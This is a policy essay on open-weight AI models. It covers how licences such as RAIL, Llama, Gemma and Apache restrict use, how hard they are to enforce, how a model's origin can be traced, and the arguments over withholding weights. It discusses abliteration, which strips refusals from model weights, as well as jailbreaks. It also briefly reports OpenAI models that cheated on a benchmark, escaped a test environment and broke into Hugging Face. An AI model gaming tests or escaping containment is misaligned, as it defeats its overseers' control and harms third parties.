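Customers of a hosted model accept terms of service, which can ban lawful uses as well as crimes. In 2024, for example, OpenAI did not let customers generate material for election campaigns. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. A company that finds misuse can ban the account without going to court.

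Developers have revealed little about how they enforce their use restrictions. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that ten leading developers all published lists of permitted and prohibited uses, but only three explained how they enforced them, and only two gave users any reason when enforcing them.

The rules can depend on how someone gets the model. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a programmer posting as Dawid_M asked what Google allows people to build with Gemma 4. The reply was that Google's API terms and prohibited-use policy applied, because the programmer was using Google's API rather than downloaded weights. Anyone who downloads Gemma 4 receives it under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

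Behavioural-use licences are meant to extend rules like those in terms of service to downloaded models. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) made the case for them in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, as part of an initiative called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). At the time, OpenAI had first released only a small version of GPT-2 and then offered GPT-3 only through an API. Contractor and colleagues wanted a less drastic option for developers who worried about misuse but still wanted to share their work.

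They wrote sample clauses to show that the idea was practical. One forbade using a model to spread lies or propaganda. Others dealt with a model's limitations. A weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States predicted badly elsewhere, so its clause banned forecasts for any other region. A clause for an image-captioning program banned using it to guide blind people, because a wrong description could endanger them.

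Use of these licences grew quickly on Hugging Face, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). In September 2022, 209 repositories had a RAIL licence, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024, 41,700 did, or 24%, which made RAIL the second most common type after Apache.

Much of this growth came from a few popular models and versions people made from them. The image generator Stable Diffusion had such a licence, and image generators became the most common kind of model to use one. RAIL licences ranked fourth by number of downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences. These figures are almost three years old, and at least one large developer has since dropped its use restrictions.

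### What current licences forbid

Meta's Llama licences require users to follow a separate acceptable use policy. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military uses, espionage and creating malware, among other things. It also bans removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures", which seems to cover abliteration. The corresponding lists in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 policies don't include this clause.

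Google's older Gemma models have similar terms. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans scams, phishing, malware and "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". It is less clear that this covers abliteration, because a refusal trained into the weights may not count as a filter. Google has a separate policy for its medical models, in line with McDuff and colleagues' view that some fields need their own restrictions.

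Google dropped these restrictions for Gemma 4 by releasing it under Apache 2.0, so people who remove the model's refusals don't breach its licence by doing so. In its April 2026 announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), Google said the licence would let people build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", but didn't discuss misuse.

OpenRAIL is a family of licences that restrict harmful uses but otherwise let people use, change and share a model freely. The version for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, bans spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven behavioural-use licences, including two OpenRAIL licences and Llama 2's. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medical advice or military use. A company that combines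 two models may therefore have to follow both sets of restrictions.

| Licence | Models | Restrictions on harmful use | Main duties when sharing a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama licence | Llama 4 and earlier | A long list, including military use | Pass on the restrictions and a notice naming the licence |
| Gemma terms | Gemma models before Gemma 4 | A long list, including scams | Make the restrictions binding on the recipient and mark altered files |
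| OpenRAIL | BLOOM and others | Vary by licence | Pass on the restrictions |
| Apache 2.0 | Gemma 4 | None | Include the licence and mark altered files |
| MIT | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash | None | Include the licence and copyright notice |

Z.ai's custom licence for GLM-5.3 mainly concerns the largest hosts. Other Chinese developers have written custom licences mostly to earn money from companies that profit from their models. According to 钛媒体's *免费的代价*, Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. MiniMax sets a similar threshold for its M3 model and requires smaller commercial users to display its name. The conditions the article describes concern payment and branding, not harmful uses.

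### How the conditions pass to other users

An open-weight model may be passed on many times, so a behavioural-use licence has to apply to people who never dealt with the developer. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* require anyone who shares a covered Gemma model to include the use restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the recipient, and to supply a copy of Google's terms. Offering the model through an API counts as sharing it.

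Suppose a university fine-tunes Gemma 3 for medical questions and gives the weights to a start-up, which sells access to hospitals. The university must include the licence's use restrictions in its agreement with the start-up, and the start-up must include them in its terms for the hospitals. If the university publishes the weights without the terms, the start-up may not know the terms exist.

Some developers of altered models pass on the original model's restrictions. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* repeats much of Llama's list, including the ban on military use, with Bode's name in place of Llama's. One example doesn't show how common this is. A large survey could compare each altered model's licence with the licence of the original, but it would miss models whose developers conceal which model they altered.

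People can also add restrictions that the original developer did not set. Young, who compared ways of removing refusals, published altered versions of several models with Apache 2.0 licences and added the restrictions of an OpenRAIL licence. The altered models will answer harmful requests, but their licence forbids certain harmful uses.

### Following one breach

Suppose someone edits Gemma 3's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, fine-tunes it to write convincing scam messages and rents it to criminals through a website. This breaks Google's ban on scams and probably its ban on circumventing safety filters. Google would have to find out about the website before it could enforce the licence.

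Google can't see requests to a private copy of Gemma. Contractor and colleagues suggest that a licence could require annual audits or regular reports, which might work for a few known business customers. But people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times by April 2026, and a scammer would not report honestly. Google would probably learn of the website only from a victim, a journalist, the police or its own investigators.

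Google would then have to identify the operator, who could use a false name and a server in another country. Without account records, its investigators would have to start with the website.

### Proving which model someone used

The operator might deny using Gemma, and Google would need evidence to prove otherwise. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to a model's answers so that it can recognise them later. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups, green and red, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. About half the tokens in ordinary text are green by chance, so a much higher share suggests that the text is watermarked. The developer can measure this with a score:

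z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *g* is the number of green ones. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. Ordinary text would contain that many green tokens by chance less than once in 50,000 times.

Watermarking works well on a hosted model, where the developer controls the software that chooses each token. Anyone running a private copy can use software without the watermark. A developer could instead store the pattern in the weights by training the model to prefer green tokens, but fine-tuning might weaken the pattern, and rewriting the text can remove it. A surviving watermark would show which model wrote the text but not who ran it, because every downloaded copy would produce the same pattern.

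Before releasing a model, the developer can also train it to give specific, meaningless answers to a set of secret questions. An investigator could then sign up to the scam website and ask them. One matching answer might be a coincidence, but eight out of ten would be hard to explain unless the model came from Gemma. The questions have to stay secret because an operator who knows them could block them or train the model to answer differently. Revealing them as evidence in court could therefore make them useless in later cases.

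An ancestry test compares the weights of two models to find out whether one came from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights remain very similar to the original's. Two models trained separately from different random starting weights have largely unrelated weights, even if they give similar answers. The test can therefore provide strong evidence of ancestry even if the developer planted nothing in the model.

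The test is easy if the scam website's operator has published the altered weights. If the operator keeps them private, Google would need a court order to get them. Google could compare the website's answers with Gemma's, but similar answers are weaker evidence because models trained on similar data often give similar answers.

Google's terms also cover models that someone trains on Gemma's answers to make them behave like Gemma. Such a model can have completely different weights from Gemma's, so an ancestry test could miss it. Casper and colleagues list tracing models as an open technical problem. They also warn that responsibility for harm is hard to establish when many people have altered and shared a model.

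### Whether the licence binds the user

Even if Google proved that the website uses Gemma, it would have to show that the operator is legally bound by Gemma's terms. Contractor and colleagues describe two possible claims, breach of contract and infringement of intellectual property. Someone can breach a contract only if they agreed to it. Google tries to ensure this by stating that anyone who uses a covered Gemma model accepts the terms, wherever they got the model. A court might still reject this if the operator downloaded an altered copy from a stranger and never saw the terms.

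Copyright applies whether or not the operator has agreed to the licence. If the weights are protected by copyright, the operator needs permission to copy them, and the licence gives that permission only on certain conditions. But copyright generally protects works that people create, and the numbers in a weights file are calculated by a training program. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices when they selected the data and designed the model. Those choices did influence the weights, but it is uncertain whether that is enough for copyright to protect them.

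McDuff and colleagues say it is unclear how copyright rules apply to AI systems. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence requires anyone who distributes the model to include a copyright notice in Meta's name, but the notice doesn't prove that a copyright exists. Trade-secret law is unlikely to help either, because it protects information kept secret, and the developer has published the weights.

This uncertainty matters more for behavioural-use licences than for permissive ones. A developer that wants to ban scams, surveillance or military use needs the restrictions to bind everyone who gets a copy, while one that uses the MIT licence has little to enforce except the duty to keep a notice.

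### Finding a court and a remedy

Google's terms send disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California. If the website's operator lives abroad and ignores the case, Google might win a judgment but still need a court in the operator's country to enforce it. Some countries' courts might refuse.

Google could also end the operator's licence, which would require them to delete every copy of the model. The terms reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google cannot remotely disable a weights file on someone else's computer. It would have to trust the operator to delete the copies or persuade a court to order an inspection.

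Compensation is also a problem. Courts usually base damages for breach of contract on the claimant's loss, and Google may have lost very little because it gave the model away. The people who lost money to the scams have no agreement with the operator under Google's terms, so they would have to rely on other law.

Criminal law offers better remedies than a licence when someone uses Gemma to commit fraud. Fraud is illegal with or without the model, and the police, unlike Google, have powers to identify suspects and seize their computers. A licence can add more when the law allows a use that the developer wants to prevent.

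A developer may find it easier to ask a website to remove an altered model than to sue the person who made it. Hugging Face, for example, can take down models under its own content policy without deciding whether copyright protects weights.

### Military use of Llama

Military research is often legal in the country where it takes place, so Llama's ban on military use can prohibit work that criminal law allows. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used Llama to develop a military tool. Meta said the use was unauthorised.

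The researchers had described their work in a published paper, so identifying them and the model didn't require searching private computers or running an ancestry test. But proof of a breach is of limited use if no court will act on it, and Meta had no practical way to make researchers linked to a foreign military delete their copies.

The same month, Meta opened Llama to US government agencies and their contractors for national security work. *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* names Lockheed Martin and Oracle among the companies involved. Oracle's work included summarising aircraft maintenance documents with Llama so that technicians could diagnose problems faster. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, government agencies and others to contact the company if its policy prohibits what they want to do.

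The ban is therefore partly a permission system. A US defence contractor has lawyers and a business relationship to protect, so it has good reason to seek Meta's approval. The Chinese researchers could download and use the model without that approval. If Meta wanted to keep Llama away from foreign militaries while letting the US government use it, the licence mainly restricted the organisations Meta was willing to approve.

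### A researcher who withheld altered models

Young's study provides more direct evidence that use restrictions can affect what people publish. In November 2026 Young had versions of Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B with their refusals removed. Young published the Gemma 4 versions, which that model's Apache 2.0 licence allows, but withheld all five Gemma 2 versions because Google's policy might forbid sharing them. Young had changed both models in similar ways, so the difference in licences explains the decision unusually clearly.

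Young was unsure whether the policy prohibited sharing the models and chose to be cautious. Google did not have to threaten legal action or even know about the models. A licence can have this effect on people who publish under their own names and want to follow the rules.

Withholding the models probably had little effect on what attackers could obtain. Young found that someone else had already published a version of Gemma 2 27B with its refusals removed, which anyone could download. Young did not test how well that version worked, so the withheld models might have been more useful to an attacker. Young writes that a licence states the permitted use but is not a technical control.

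### The open-source objection

The Open Source Definition, the standard for which software licences count as open source, does not allow a licence to exclude particular people or fields of work, so a hospital, a weapons company and a political campaign must all receive the same rights. Behavioural-use licences exclude some uses by design, which breaks this rule. Supporters of the rule can argue that legislatures and courts should decide which uses are wrong, not the company that trained the model.

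The rule also has practical benefits. Programmers often combine many pieces of software, and each added condition makes it harder to know what they may do with the result. McDuff and colleagues note that some open-source licences, such as the GPL, may be incompatible with an OpenRAIL licence, so a developer might be unable to combine software released under the two in one product. Small teams may lack the legal expertise to sort this out, and one researcher McDuff and colleagues interviewed said that licensing was "not our expertise".

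Vague restrictions make this worse. Contractor and colleagues cite a licence for the data format JSON that required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Most people can convince themselves that their work isn't evil, so the condition gives them little guidance. A careful company might avoid the software because its lawyers can't say what counts as evil, while a careless one uses it anyway.

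Use restrictions can also hinder defensive security work. A security company may need to write malicious code to test a system, and a broad ban on malware has no obvious exception for this. KIberblick notes that companies with their own hardware can run GLM-5.3 without terms of use that prevent them from analysing security flaws. A developer could add exceptions for authorised testing, but these would lengthen the licence and still rely on users to judge honestly whether they qualify.

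Supporters of behavioural-use licences can accept most of this and still think the licences are worthwhile. Contractor and colleagues argue that large organisations review the licences of software they use and tend to follow them to avoid expensive lawsuits. A bank's lawyers might stop a team from using a model for surveillance if the licence forbids that use, even though the developer would never have found out. The restrictions can also warn honest users about a model's weaknesses, as the weather clause does. Contractor and colleagues did not measure how often licences change companies' decisions, and a decision not to use a model usually leaves no public record.

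The stronger case for a licence is that a developer can enforce it against large, visible companies. A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 advertises the model by name, has a known address and owns assets that a court could seize. Moonshot could easily find the service and identify its owner, and it wouldn't need a watermark to prove which model the company was selling. A signed contract with Moonshot would also show that the company had agreed to terms.

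Developers could use this leverage for safety as well as payment. Z.ai partly does this with its security review, but only for the largest hosts. Moonshot's $20 million threshold would cover many more. 钛媒体 found more than ten outside companies offering Kimi K3, including several that bought their own computing power to run it. A licence that required companies above Moonshot's threshold to filter requests and keep records could restore some safeguards for their customers.

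## Whether weaker safeguards are a reason to withhold weights

A developer that never publishes a model's weights keeps the filters, monitoring, bans and recalls that depend on hosting. Whether developers should therefore withhold weights depends on how much harm those safeguards prevent and what everyone else loses. The argument for withholding has five premises:

1. Some models can seriously help people cause catastrophic harm, such as a pandemic or attacks on essential computer networks.
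2. The safeguards on hosted models prevent much of this harm.
3. No safeguard that survives release prevents as much.
4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. The harm that a release adds outweighs its benefits.

If all five are true of a model, its developer should keep the weights private. The first is false of most small models, so the dispute is about the most capable ones.

### Who makes the argument

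Few people publicly defend the whole argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* asked who was leading the campaign against open weights and found that nobody had admitted to leading it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that capable open-weight models are harder to control because developers can't revoke or update the weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). But in July 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported. In the same statement, Anthropic asks for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Astral Codex Ten calls this position ambiguous. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's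 support for open models without dangerous capabilities could soon exclude the strongest ones.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepts parts of the argument. In *The Defender's Window* (August 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had begun releasing its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. He also warned that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". This was presumably GLM-5.3, though he didn't name it. He urged companies to improve their defences quickly, but did not ask anyone to withhold weights. A month earlier, according to Fortune (2026), he had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing".

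Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from hosted models, so restrictions on open models would weaken their cheaper competitors. Brockman's essay also recommends OpenAI's security tools. Lawfare repeats an unnamed source's claim that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the US government for a ban every few months. Amodei rejects the accusation that he is protecting Anthropic's business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

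The best-known opponent of restrictions, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Huang led the July open letter supporting open weights. Google and OpenAI signed a few days after it came out, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

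### How much harm a release adds

A model can be very helpful to criminals and still add little harm if they can get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore argue that the debate should be about marginal risk. They propose estimating it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
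2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that research on misuse rarely completed these steps, so it could not establish how much open models added.

Whether weaker safeguards are a reason to withhold weights depends on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in sexual images made without the subject's consent. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* describes similar evidence from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. People who make child sexual abuse images prefer open models because these run offline, where moderation is unlikely. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software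 flaws, but they wrote before models could build advanced exploits.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some commentators predicted disaster if criminals got hold of a model that capable at hacking. In October, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that GLM-5.3 had since reached that level and its weights had been public for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk.

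Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws and the number of reported hacks rose. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visiting Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still need to get people to visit.

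Lambert admits to not being a security expert and has a stake in open models. An earlier post, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026), advertises newsletter subscriptions and Lambert's research on training open agents.

The lack of a known disaster is weak evidence about stronger models and hardly any evidence about biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic.

Marginal risk also depends on what other developers have already published. OpenAI used this comparison to justify releasing gpt-oss, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call it "a moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10% over the one before, the risk would be 2.6 times as high, although no single increase looked large.

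### Hosted safeguards fail too

People jailbreak hosted models too, and a report of one jailbreak led to the US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. If hosted safeguards often fail, withholding weights gives up the benefits of openness for limited protection. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, adds that when an American model is restricted, the same abilities remain available elsewhere and the United States can no longer watch how people use them.

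But an imperfect hosted safeguard can still be worth having. A jailbreak for Claude may stop working within weeks, and Anthropic can search its records for others who used it, whereas someone with a private copy of GLM-5.3 can remove its refusals permanently. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that the techniques that often defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed on Claude.

Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights cannot prevent harm caused by the developer's own systems. In July, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which didn't require the public to have the weights. Brockman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. A developer that underestimates a model and then publishes its weights can't correct the mistake by withdrawing the model.

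It is harder to dispute that the safeguards that survive release are weaker. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei has proposed against misuse assume attackers don't have the weights. Tamper-resistant training has done little to change this. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better, and for some narrow subjects it might protect the public well enough to make withholding the weights unnecessary. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss tamper-resistant models and unlearning, and call for more investment in both.

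### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but people disagree about how much this should matter. A developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, so waiting has a value of its own if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 5 a month for 24 months, but has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 1,000. Publishing its weights immediately has a positive expected value, 120 − 100 = 20, but waiting could be better. If six months of hosted testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait for the result and publish only if the model was safe. The remaining 18 months of benefits would be worth 90, so waiting would have an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81, about four times that of publishing immediately.

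Real tests are much less conclusive, because attackers may find methods that testers missed. Waiting also helps less if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Huang's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. On this view, outsiders who can inspect a model will find and fix its problems. The comparison is limited because users of Linux, an open-source operating system, want its flaws fixed, while someone who wants to misuse a model does not want a version with repaired refusals. Programmers can also read code to find out why it fails, which is much harder with billions of weights.

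A better argument is that defenders can use open models to secure other software. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's hacking abilities can help defenders as well as attackers, and Hugging Face used its predecessor to investigate the July break-in. But defenders can often use a hosted model instead. Brockman asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check a personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. Open weights help most when a defender can't send sensitive data to another company, is blocked by a hosted model's filters, or doesn't qualify for vetted access.

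Biology could favour attackers much more than hacking does. A software company can sometimes write a fix in hours and send it to every customer, though many customers are slow to install it. Amodei worries that future models could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. A developer might therefore reasonably publish a model that is good at hacking but withhold one that is equally good at biology. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to determine whether a model would help someone make such a weapon.

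### If others publish anyway

A developer that withholds its weights can't stop others from publishing theirs, and governments seem to expect that others will. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep attackers from gaining such abilities.

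David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, uses a similar argument against compulsory testing. He called Amodei's proposal "a DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, according to Fortune (2026). He predicted that long queues for model approval would put the United States behind China, because Chinese developers would not face the same rules. As a technology investor, Sacks may gain if AI companies face fewer rules.

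A developer with the third-best open model has good reason to think its release will change little, because attackers can already download better ones. This argument is much weaker for the developer with the best model, since nobody else has published an equal. That developer decides when attackers can first run a model of that strength in private, and even a few months' delay gives defenders more time to fix software.

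Common rules could stop each developer from citing the others to justify releasing weights, but no government can impose them on every developer. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open models and decided against it. A US ban on Chinese weights would have stopped law-abiding American companies from using them, but criminals could have kept downloading copies from elsewhere.

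### Who would control the strongest models

Withholding weights leaves a few companies in charge of the most capable AI. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. The institute doesn't sell AI models, but it has received large donations from a foundation set up by Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle rents out computing power for AI.

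Government control raises the same concern. The Stimson Center's commentary *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. For example, the order against Fable 5, a single letter, cut off users around the world within hours. A European hospital running its own copy of an open model would not have lost access.

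Supporters of withholding weights can reply that the public would still have open models a few months or years behind the best, which would preserve many benefits for research and business. But this would not address Seger's concern if most of the power comes from having the strongest model. Competition between hosted services also helps only partly, because they can all refuse the same customers or give in to pressure from the same government.

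Casper, who led the survey of open-weight safeguards, considers the danger of open models very large, but also said in a talk that it is hard to overstate how much good they do by spreading power and enabling safety research. Withholding weights is not automatically the cautious choice, because catastrophic misuse and extreme concentration of power could both be very hard to reverse.

### Thresholds and tiers of access

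Most middle positions would let developers publish some models and not others. Under a capability threshold, a developer would publish the weights only if deliberately altered versions of the model stayed below a set limit. The limit could vary by subject, with a stricter one for biology than for hacking.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tiers instead of a single limit, with stricter release conditions for more capable models. Developers might share some weights only with verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. A university could then study a model's activations without the weights being public. However, every verified user would hold a complete copy, and one theft or leak would make the weights public. The scheme therefore suits a few well-secured laboratories better than thousands of small companies.

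Who sets the limit also matters. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want developers, governments and outside evaluators to agree on common standards. Calcalist reports that OpenAI has asked the Trump administration to make security testing of new models compulsory, and points out that restrictions on competitors could benefit OpenAI. If an independent body set the limits and ran the tests, companies would have less opportunity to choose rules that favour their own products.

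### Strengthening defences instead

Some people think the debate over access distracts from more useful work. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe wants the discussion to move beyond denying attackers the best models. The Stimson Center argues that trying to keep those models from attackers may divert money and attention from fixing weak computer systems.

Better defences would help against attackers who use open models, jailbroken hosted models or no AI at all. Özcan and colleagues suggest stronger security standards for power grids and nuclear plants, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone might need to make a virus. They also suggest that bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons share information with AI safety institutes, so that both learn about new threats earlier.

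Defensive measures take time, so they work better alongside a delayed release than as a substitute for one. A company can start scanning its code this week, but replacing old equipment in a power grid takes years. Defence is a convincing alternative to withholding weights only where defenders can finish the important work before attackers get the model.

### Laws that assume the developer keeps control

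Several recent laws require developers to monitor or correct their models, which is much harder after the weights are public. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. If the European Commission finds a serious enough risk, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An open-weight developer can only partly comply, because it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

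According to the Act's introductory text, early notice is especially valuable for models that developers plan to release openly, because corrective measures may be harder to carry out after release. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, also recognises that misuse is difficult to monitor after release. Özcan and colleagues write that the code therefore encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will use or adapt the model.

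The code also applies a form of marginal risk, since developers don't have to follow its security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a weaker model. But it also means each strong open-weight release can reduce what the code requires of other developers.

People who alter a model have few duties under the Act. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone as the provider of a new model only if the alteration used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, uses a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes an abliterated frontier model would usually not become responsible for testing it.

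California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. An open-weight developer has no records of private use, so it may never discover an incident. The law also requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, a duty that ends when they publish the weights.

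SB 53 measures a model's help against a different baseline from the EU code's. Developers assessing catastrophic risk can disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. So a developer can't dismiss dangerous instructions simply because a competitor's open model also provides them. This partly avoids the moving baseline that troubled Özcan and colleagues.

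The US government's 2026 voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open models. CAISI has still tested several, but usually after release or shortly before it. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because their developers can correct so little afterwards.
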